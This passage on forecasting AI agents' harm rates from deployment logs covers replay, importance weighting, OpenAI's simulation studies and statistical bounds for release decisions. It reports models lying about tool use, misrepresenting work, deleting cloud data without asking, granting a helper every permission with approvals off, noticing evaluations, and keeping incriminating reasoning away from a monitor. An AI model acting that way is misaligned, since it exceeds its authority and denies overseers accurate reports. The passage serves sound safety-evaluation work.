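The log doesn't need an example of the replayed action, because the new agent takes that action itself. Overlap at that step therefore no longer matters, and the evaluator doesn't need the old agent's propensities. Nothing unrecorded can have influenced both the replayed choice and its outcome. For instance, a reviewer who knew which repositories had backups let only half of 10,000 proposed commands run, which made the logged harm rate 2.8% instead of 5.5%. If the evaluator ran all 10,000 commands in exact copies of the repositories, they would cause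 550 harms, which gives the correct rate of 5.5%.

The copies must be exact. If copying gave every repository a backup, the measured harm rate would be 1%. Replay therefore still needs an environment that responds to the new action as the real one would. It also needs a grader that detects harm as reliably in the new agent's responses as in the old one's, and logged contexts that represent those the new agent will meet.

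### The contexts still come from the old agent

The last requirement fails in the coding example. Suppose an evaluator replays the second step of all 20,000 logged sessions with the always-direct agent, and the environment and grader are perfect. Errors had already occurred in 30% of the sessions, so the estimate is

$$0.7\times2\%+0.3\times12\%=5.0\%.$$

The always-direct agent's actual harm rate is 6.0%, because it would cause errors in 40% of sessions. Replay gave 5.0% because it replaced the old agent's second action but kept its first, which was cautious half the time. Ordinary standardisation also gave 5.0%, for the same reason.

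| Agent | Replay of step 2 | Actual harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always cautious | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Old agent | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Always direct | 5.0% | 6.0% |

Replay makes both new agents look more like the old one than they are. This is probably common, since an agent that is bolder late in a session is usually bolder early on too.

The evaluator can correct the contexts by weighting each one by the actions that led to it. For a replay of step $t$,

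$$\hat R(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\prod_{s<t}\frac{\pi(A_{i,s}\mid H_{i,s})}{b(A_{i,s}\mid H_{i,s})}\right]Y_i^{\text{replay}},$$

where $Y_i^{\text{replay}}$ is the graded outcome after the new agent has taken over. In the example, contexts with a direct start get a weight of 2 and the others get 0. Errors then make up 40% of the weighted contexts, and the estimate is 6.0%. The effective sample size is 10,000, compared with 3,125 for weighting both actions. The same calculation gives 6.0% even if the old agent never acted directly after an error, a gap that neither weights nor fitted models could fill. It does bring back the need for propensities and overlap at the earlier steps, and for a late step in a long session the weights become as extreme as before.

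### OpenAI's deployment simulation study

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of replay so far in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four of OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. To forecast how a new model would behave, they sampled user messages at random from conversations with its predecessor, kept everything up to that message, and had the new model reply. A language model then graded only that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. After each release, the same graders measured the actual rates.

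The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team filed forecasts before the release, improved its simulation afterwards, and filed new ones on April 20. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

Across the 60 combinations of model and category, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. These figures are less impressive than they look because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the paper's category figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for simply reusing the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

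Forecasting the direction of change is a better test. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult real prompts that OpenAI already used to judge models before release. In the 13 cases where the actual rate of a category of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and Challenging Prompts 7 times (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where no model had failed any prompt. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and Challenging Prompts in 7. The simulation's three correct forecasts on extremism were probably based on one or two flagged replies each. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

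The simulation did not beat the simplest baseline, which predicts that every rate will stay the same. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
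|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A developer would want to know about the threefold rise in lying about tools before release, and could not have inferred it from the previous rate. But the forecast was wrong about calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

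The simulation was closer to the new policy's actual rate than the previous rate was in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This subset favours the simulation because it includes only categories where the previous rate was wrong by at least that much. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change this much.

Williams and colleagues report that they corrected two errors in the baselines after seeing the outcomes, and that both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison. The corrected comparison with Challenging Prompts gave p = 0.047, which they decline to call confirmatory. The forecasts filed before the release had not significantly beaten either baseline.

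The study also suggests that replay can reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search through simulated replies would have found it before that release. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it concerns only one, fairly common behaviour.

An evaluator who needs the rate of harm per session has to count the sessions that contain harm, because the rate per reply doesn't determine it. If sessions have 20 replies each, a rate of 10 harmful replies per 100,000 could mean that anywhere from 10 to 200 sessions per 100,000 contain harm, depending on whether the harmful replies cluster in a few sessions.

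### Why the environment caused the largest errors

After the release, Williams and colleagues could separate the two main sources of error. They write $5.4\to5.2$ for GPT-5.4 replying in contexts from GPT-5.2, and $5.4\to5.4$ for GPT-5.4 replying in contexts from its own release. With $r$ for the rate of some misbehaviour, the forecast's error is a product:

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{contexts}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment}}.$$

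Apart from chance, the second ratio would be 1 if the simulation treated the model exactly as the real product did. Its departures from 1 accounted for most of the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. If the simulation had matched the product exactly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed this.

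The small context error is encouraging but depends on the setting. Users write much of each chat, and they probably made similar requests to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues warn against expecting the same result when a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't. Traffic also changes while a model stays the same. In their data, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within a release than between releases, although system prompt changes explain some of this. They suggest taking contexts from the most recent weeks.

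A developer can measure the environment error before a release by replaying the old model in its own contexts and comparing the simulated rates with the actual ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, does this with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. To predict the change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the new family, OpenAI compared the two models' simulated rates. If the simulation halves both rates, the ratio between them is still correct.

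This comparison doesn't remove the context error. In the coding example, replay estimates the always-direct agent's harm rate at 1.5 times the old agent's, but the true ratio is 1.8. An environment error cancels only if it affects both models equally, which is doubtful when only one of them uses the tool that the simulation gets wrong.

OpenAI also made forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it later changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the forecasts with the actual rates.

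### Older public conversations as contexts

Outside researchers rarely have access to a developer's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, where guessing would score 50%.

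Contexts two or three years out of date still give a rough estimate for ordinary chat, but the estimates are much worse for agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) identified six categories as most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, so the sample contains few situations like those in the middle of a long task.

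### Simulated tools for coding agents

To replay a coding agent, an evaluator needs both the logged text and an environment that can respond to the new agent's commands. Running those commands on live systems could cause the harm the evaluator wants to forecast, but it is often impossible to rebuild the systems exactly as they were at the time of the log.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model write the tools' answers. They tested this on about 120,000 logged runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by OpenAI's own employees. GPT-5.5 took over at the last turn of each run. For a coding agent, one turn can include many commands before the final reply. The simulator could use four sources of information:

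- the rest of the original run, so that a repeated command could get the same answer
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier commands and their results
- read-only access to network services

A judge, also a language model, then saw the real and simulated endings of a run side by side and had to pick the real one. It mistakenly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time with none of these sources and 49.5% of the time with all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

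This is an impressive result for typical runs, but safety depends on unusual ones. If the simulator were obviously wrong in one run in a thousand, perhaps the runs in which a command destroys data, the 49.5% would fall by only about 0.05 points. Comparing simulated rates of misbehaviour with known rates is a better check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex runs, the simulated rates were close to the real ones ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI).

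OpenAI has since used the method before releasing two stronger models. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. When it monitored the model's use inside the company, it found increases of similar size. This is the best evidence so far that replay can forecast an agent's behaviour, but some of the contexts came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the context shift was smaller than in a true forecast.

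OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs as seriously misaligned, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. If the flags are treated as independent, the 95% interval for this reduction is roughly 30% to 69%, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but two other explanations are harder to dismiss.

Astra may have noticed that it was in a simulation. In the earlier chat study, GPT-5.2 judged replayed conversations to be tests about as often as real ones (5.1% and 5.4%), compared with 99% to 100% of runs from ordinary evaluations. In the Codex simulation, however, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from a mixture of models. OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness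 and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra. That makes awareness a less likely explanation, but Astra could have been aware without saying so in its reasoning.

The other explanation is that the monitor misses more of Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's. It judges misalignment from a model's written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things there. If the monitor caught Astra's serious misbehaviour at half the rate it caught Sol's, this alone would account for nearly all of the fall. Astra also caused fewer harmful outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in OpenAI's simulated workplaces, so some of the improvement is probably real, but how much is uncertain.

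### Longer sessions

Williams and colleagues simulated several turns of a chat in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. The result may differ for agents, because a long task's context consists largely of the agent's own work.

Suppose a session has 50 steps, and at each one the agent may give itself broader permissions than the task needs, which it then keeps. The old agent does this with probability 0.1% per step and the new one with probability 1%. Once an agent has these permissions, each later step has a 1% chance of causing harm. On average, the old agent already has the permissions at 2.4% of its steps, and the new agent would have them at 21% of its own. An evaluator who has the new agent redo single steps from the old agent's sessions will therefore underestimate the new agent's harm nearly ninefold, even with perfect tools and a perfect grader.

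The same replays would show that the new agent takes the permissions ten times as often, but only if evaluators grade that step. Evaluators of long sessions should therefore grade the steps that create danger as well as the harm itself. OpenAI's monitor flagged such a step in the simulated Codex runs. Asked to set up an hourly helper to fix failing tests, Astra enabled every available action for the helper and turned off approval for each one.

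The new agent can also take over earlier. If it takes over at the user's first request, none of the context comes from the old agent's actions, but the simulator has to supply every later event, including the user's replies in chats. Small errors then accumulate, as they do in any learned simulator of whole sessions.

Giving the simulator access to the original run can make this worse. Suppose the simulator in the coding example reports an error whenever the logged session had one, whatever the new agent does. The always-direct agent will then encounter errors in 30% of sessions instead of 40%, and the estimate will be 5.0% again, even though the agent made both decisions itself. Williams and colleagues note that the original run is less useful when the new model takes a very different path. An evaluator could hide the original results from the simulator after the first command that differs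 from the log.

Replaying the same sessions from several starting points is also useful. In the coding example with a faithful environment, the harm rate is 5.0% when the replay starts at step 2 and 6.0% when it starts at step 1. A rise like this means either that the new agent creates more dangerous situations than the old one did or that the simulator's errors are accumulating. Replaying the old agent from the same points helps distinguish the two, because its harm rate is known and should be the same from every starting point.

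## Bounding rare harms and deciding about release

Replay, weighting and the g-formula all give a best estimate of the new agent's harm rate. A developer deciding about release also needs an upper bound, a rate the true one is unlikely to exceed. If no session ended in harm, the best estimate is zero, whether there were 50 sessions or 50,000. But an agent that causes harm once in 1,000 sessions has a 61% chance of completing 500 without causing any.

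### What a clean record rules out

If an agent's harm rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent sessions contain no harm is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. This falls to 5% when $np$ reaches 3, so after $n$ sessions without harm the 95% upper bound is

$$p\le\frac3n.$$

Medical researchers call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when some were claiming no deaths or complications in their keyhole operations. If an agent causes no harm in 100,000 representative sessions, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.003%. One harm raises the bound to 4.7/n, or 0.0047%.

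Small tests therefore rule out very little. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes robot skills that had to complete 100 trial runs without a safety abort. A skill that aborts in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of passing.

The bound can also be far above the rate that matters. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes 6,000 patients who each take a drug for six months, a total of 3,000 patient-years. If none has liver failure, the upper bound is one case per 1,000 patient-years. But if liver failure normally occurs once per 100,000 patient-years, the drug could be making it nearly 100 times as common.

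*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If an agent's grader catches only 30% of harms, the upper bound on the harm rate after 100,000 sessions without a flag rises from 0.003% to 0.01%. The scale of the release also matters, because a rate of 0.003% means 300 harms in 10 million sessions.

Some harms take many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages. Suppose the agent fails all ten tests at each of four stages. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, testers can say with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task within 169 single-stage attempts is at most 1%. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that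 bound for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a stage in deployment than from the testers' prepared starting points, and the tests can't check this assumption.

### Unequal weights and repeated users

When an evaluator reweights the log, the obvious change is to replace $n$ with the effective sample size. If 100,000 sessions without harm have an effective sample size of 500, the upper bound rises from 0.003% to 0.6%.

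This is only a rough guide, because effective sample size doesn't depend on which sessions contain harm. Suppose about five of the 100,000 sessions have a weight of 2,000 and the rest have weights of about 0.9. The effective sample size is about 500, and those five sessions represent 10% of what the new agent would do. If 60% of that behaviour led to harm, the new agent's harm rate would be at least 6%, ten times the supposed upper bound. Yet about one in 20 logs of this size would contain no examples of that harm.

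A safer bound uses the largest weight that any session could have, $w_{\max}$. With full overlap, the new agent's harm rate can't exceed $w_{\max}$ times the old agent's, so after $n$ sessions without harm

$$R(\pi)\le w_{\max}\times\frac3n,$$

which is 6% in this example. In long sessions the bound is useless. According to *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021), the largest weight can reach about 10 billion after only ten steps, even if the old policy takes every action with a probability above 0.1.

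Epidemiologists have a similar problem with age-adjusted death rates, which are also weighted sums of rare events. *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals* notes that no exact interval is known for these rates. Only one approximate method, by Fay and Feuer, had covered the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level in every setting studied, and its intervals are often too wide.

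The rule of three also assumes that sessions are independent. Suppose 1,000 users contribute 100 sessions each, and the agent damages a user's files either in every session or in none, depending on how that user's computer is set up. The log then has only 1,000 independent observations, so the upper bound is 0.3% instead of 0.003%. An evaluator who resamples or splits a log should keep each user's sessions together.

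None of these calculations covers harm in behaviour that the log never contains, however many clean sessions it has.

### High-confidence off-policy evaluation

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived a bound for weighted logs that doesn't depend on the largest possible weight. Each session has a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better. They multiply the score by the importance weight and cap the result at a number $c$. If the capped values have mean $\bar Y$ and variance $s^2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the new policy's average score is at least

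$$\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)\,s^2}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The square root term allows for variation in the sample, and the last term allows for rare large values that the sample may have missed. Lowering the cap $c$ reduces the mean, but raising it increases the last term. Thomas and colleagues use one twentieth of the log to choose $c$ and the rest to calculate the bound.

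A test of the method used 100,000 sessions of Mountain Car, with 20 steps each. The largest possible weighted score was about 2.5 billion, but the average was 0.191 and the largest observed was 316. The method gave a 95% lower bound of 0.154 on the true average. A standard bound that depends on the largest possible value gave −5,831,000, which is uninformative because the score can't be negative.

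The second test used an advertising simulator built from a large company's data. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per session and the new one 0.086, an improvement of 12%. It took 2 million sessions to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better.

Judging safety requires an upper bound on harm. Capping makes harm look rarer, so it isn't safe to use when bounding harm directly. An evaluator can instead score harmless sessions as 1 and harmful ones as 0, compute a lower bound on the harmless share, and subtract it from 100% to get an upper bound on the harmful share.

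The table applies three methods to the always-direct coding agent, whose true harm rate is 6.0%. In the second log, the old agent never acted directly after an error. The formula uses a cap of 8, the largest weight in this example.

| 95% upper bound on harm | Full coverage | Log with gap |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation, counting harms | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| Formula, counting harms | 7.4% | 2.1% |
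| Formula, counting harmless sessions | 10.7% | 45.5% |

Only the last row is valid for both logs. Uncovered sessions add nothing to the weighted harmless share, so this method in effect treats them all as harmful. When harm is rare, the method needs a very large number of sessions to give a useful bound. Even with full coverage and a mean squared weight of only 2, bringing the bound within 0.1 percentage points of the estimate would take more than 7 million sessions.

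Approximate bounds need less data. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) credits Thomas and colleagues with showing that the bootstrap, which recalculates an estimate on many random resamples of the log, can improve data efficiency by a factor of about ten. Their companion paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), found that one version kept its error rate near the intended 5% on data with a few very large values. But that was for a lower bound on a desirable score, and an upper bound on rare harm depends on large values that may be missing from the log. If the log contains no harms, neither does any resample, so the bootstrap's upper bound is zero.

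### Choosing among many candidates

A developer with 20 candidate agents may test them all on one log and keep the one with the lowest estimated harm rate. Suppose every candidate's true rate is 1% and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.3 percentage points. The lowest estimate will then average about 0.44%. Sharing a log makes the errors in the estimates more alike, which reduces this bias but seldom removes it.

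Upper bounds have the same problem. Thomas and colleagues point out that testing two policies, with an error rate of $\delta$ for each test, can produce an overall error rate of $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, limits the overall error rate for $k$ rounds of their procedure to $k\delta$, or 1 if that is smaller.

They choose a candidate using one fifth of the log and test only that candidate on the rest. If it fails, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of trying the runner-up. Alternatively, an evaluator can test every candidate with a stricter error rate of $\delta/k$. For $k=20$ candidates, the rule of three becomes a rule of six, because $\ln(20/0.05)\approx6$. Doubling the bound is a modest increase, but the stricter error rate works only if the developer fixed the list of candidates before seeing any outcomes.

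It is also better to rank candidates by their bounds than by their estimates, because a candidate with poor coverage can have a low estimate by luck. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) did this for single-decision problems and chose better policies than the main competing methods did.

Picking the evaluation method that gives the most favorable result creates the same bias as picking the agent with the best estimate. Voloshin, Le and colleagues, in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 methods in eight environments and found that none was consistently best. They also consider tuning these methods impractical, because there is nothing to check the settings against. An evaluator should therefore name the main method in the protocol before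 seeing its estimate.

### How severe the worst sessions are

A harm rate counts the loss of one file and the loss of a company's database equally. If the log records the size of each loss $L_i$, the same weights estimate how often the new agent would exceed any given loss $\ell$:

$$\Pr(L^{\pi}>\ell)\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_i\,\mathbf 1\{L_i>\ell\},$$

where the last factor is 1 if the loss exceeded $\ell$ and 0 otherwise. Repeating this for every $\ell$ gives the whole distribution of losses. Chandak and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both published methods of this kind in 2021. From the distribution, an evaluator can calculate the average loss in the worst 0.1% of sessions, a measure called *conditional value at risk*.

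Suppose one agent loses 10 files in 1% of sessions, and another loses 10,000 files in 0.001% of sessions. Both lose 0.1 files per session on average. In their worst 0.1% of sessions, the first loses an average of 10 files per session and the second 100.

Logs contain little evidence about such rare events. With an effective sample size of 500, the worst 0.1% amounts to half a session. The estimated chance of a loss larger than any in the log is always zero. For catastrophic losses, a technical limit is more reliable than a statistical one. If permissions confine the agent to one project, it can't delete other projects, whatever the log contains.

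### Screening candidates before live tests

Companies already use off-policy evaluation to decide which systems to try on real users. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* summarises two cases. Gilotte and colleagues (2018) used off-policy evaluation to screen recommendation systems at the advertising company Criteo, because live tests often take weeks and can lose money. A 2025 study by Egg used it to screen payment-processing policies at Adyen. Both used it to narrow down the candidates for live testing, not to replace live testing.

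In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), advertising researchers at Meta, propose a rule for when a live test is necessary. They train a classifier to predict which system chose a given ad for a given user. A candidate's *cold-start mass* is the share of its choices that the classifier rates as unlikely to have come from the old system. If the largest cold-start mass among the candidates is $\mu$ and scores run from 0 to 1, the apparent winner's true average score is at most $2\mu$ below the best candidate's, once the log is large enough for other errors to vanish. If $2\mu$ is more than the company will accept, the candidates go to a live test.

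The rule is very cautious. Even in the simulations with the best overlap, the average cold-start mass was about 12%, which allows for a loss of 24 percentage points. The best method's actual average loss was below 0.1 points at every level of overlap. But on production data with five candidates, the most accurate method picked the true winner in only 44% of subsamples, compared with 20% for random guessing. Malmir and colleagues would send those candidates to a live test because the top two were nearly tied. They have not yet tried the rule on live traffic.

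A live test of a poor agent may destroy data, which is worse than the lost clicks from testing a poor advertising system. Suppose a developer plans 30,000 live sessions to show that an agent's harm rate is below 0.01%, but the true rate is 1%. The full test would cause about 300 harms. Stopping at the first report would prevent many of them, but if users take a week to notice a loss and the agent runs 1,000 sessions a day, about 70 harms will occur before the test stops. The developer can limit that number by using the upper bound on the harm rate to decide how many sessions to allow before the first reports could arrive.

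### Four possible decisions

Before looking at any outcomes, the developer should set an acceptable harm rate. The bounds then lead to one of four decisions.

| Decision | When to make it |
|---|---|
| Reject | The lower bound on harm is above the limit, even after allowing for hidden confounding |
| Test in a sandbox | The covered behaviour passes, but a few identifiable gaps keep the upper bound above the limit |
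| Release to a small monitored group | The upper bound is below the limit after allowing for sampling error, missing coverage and hidden confounding |
| Declare the logs uninformative | The range of possible harm rates includes the limit, and the gaps are too widespread to test one by one |

Missing coverage doesn't weaken the case for rejecting a policy, since harm in uncovered sessions could only raise its harm rate. A developer whose logs are uninformative should gather new evidence, for example by replaying the agent from logged contexts, rather than treat the lack of evidence as a pass. If the harm would be severe and irreversible, sandbox tests should come before a monitored release, even when the upper bound on the harm rate is below the limit.

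The evaluator can sometimes tell in advance that a log can't support release. If the limit is 0.1% and the effective sample size is 500, even a log without harms gives an upper bound of about 0.6%.

### A worked case

A developer wants to run a new coding agent without a human reviewer and will accept data loss in at most 0.1% of sessions. The new agent will also edit production databases, which the old agent always refused to do. The log has 200,000 independent sessions. In 40,000 of them, the old agent and its reviewer did what the new agent would do alone, and each of these has a weight of about 5. Twelve of the 40,000 ended in harm, so the best estimate of the new agent's harm rate is 0.030%.

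For *sampling error*, the 95% upper bound with 12 harms in 40,000 sessions is 0.049%.

For *hidden confounding*, the developer assumes the reviewer made one decision per session, approved half of the commands, and may have known things that the log doesn't record. With $\Lambda=2$, this knowledge could at most double or halve the odds of approval, which could raise the harm rate by a factor of up to 1.5.

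For *missing coverage*, replay suggests that the new agent would edit a production database in 0.4% of sessions. If the edits caused harm in all of those sessions, they would add 0.4 percentage points to the harm rate.

| Source of uncertainty | Upper limit, this source alone | Upper limit, with those above |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | 0.049% | 0.049% |
| Hidden confounding, $\Lambda=2$ | 0.045% | 0.073% |
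| Missing coverage | 0.43% | 0.47% |

Database edits account for most of the 0.47%, which reporting only the total would hide. A log ten times the size, with the same harm rate, would reduce the total only to 0.45%. The developer should test database edits in a sandbox rather than reject the agent, because the covered sessions are comfortably below the limit.

The other two sources leave 0.027 percentage points of the limit for these edits. Since the edits occur in 0.4% of sessions, up to 6.8% of them could cause harm without exceeding the limit. By the rule of three, about 45 edits without harm in a realistic sandbox would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 6.8%. But two 95% bounds have a combined error rate of up to 10%. Using 97.5% bounds for both keeps the combined rate to at most 5% and raises the number of edits needed to about 70.

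Meanwhile, the developer could release the agent to a small group with database edits still blocked. This version's upper bound is 0.073% if $\Lambda=2$ is high enough, and the covered sessions would stay below the 0.1% limit for any $\Lambda$ up to 3.1. If users take a week to report a loss, allowing 1,400 sessions in that week would cause about one harm at the upper bound. The pilot runs without a reviewer, so 3,000 pilot sessions without harm would give an upper bound of 0.1% for users like those in the pilot, without any assumption about $\Lambda$.
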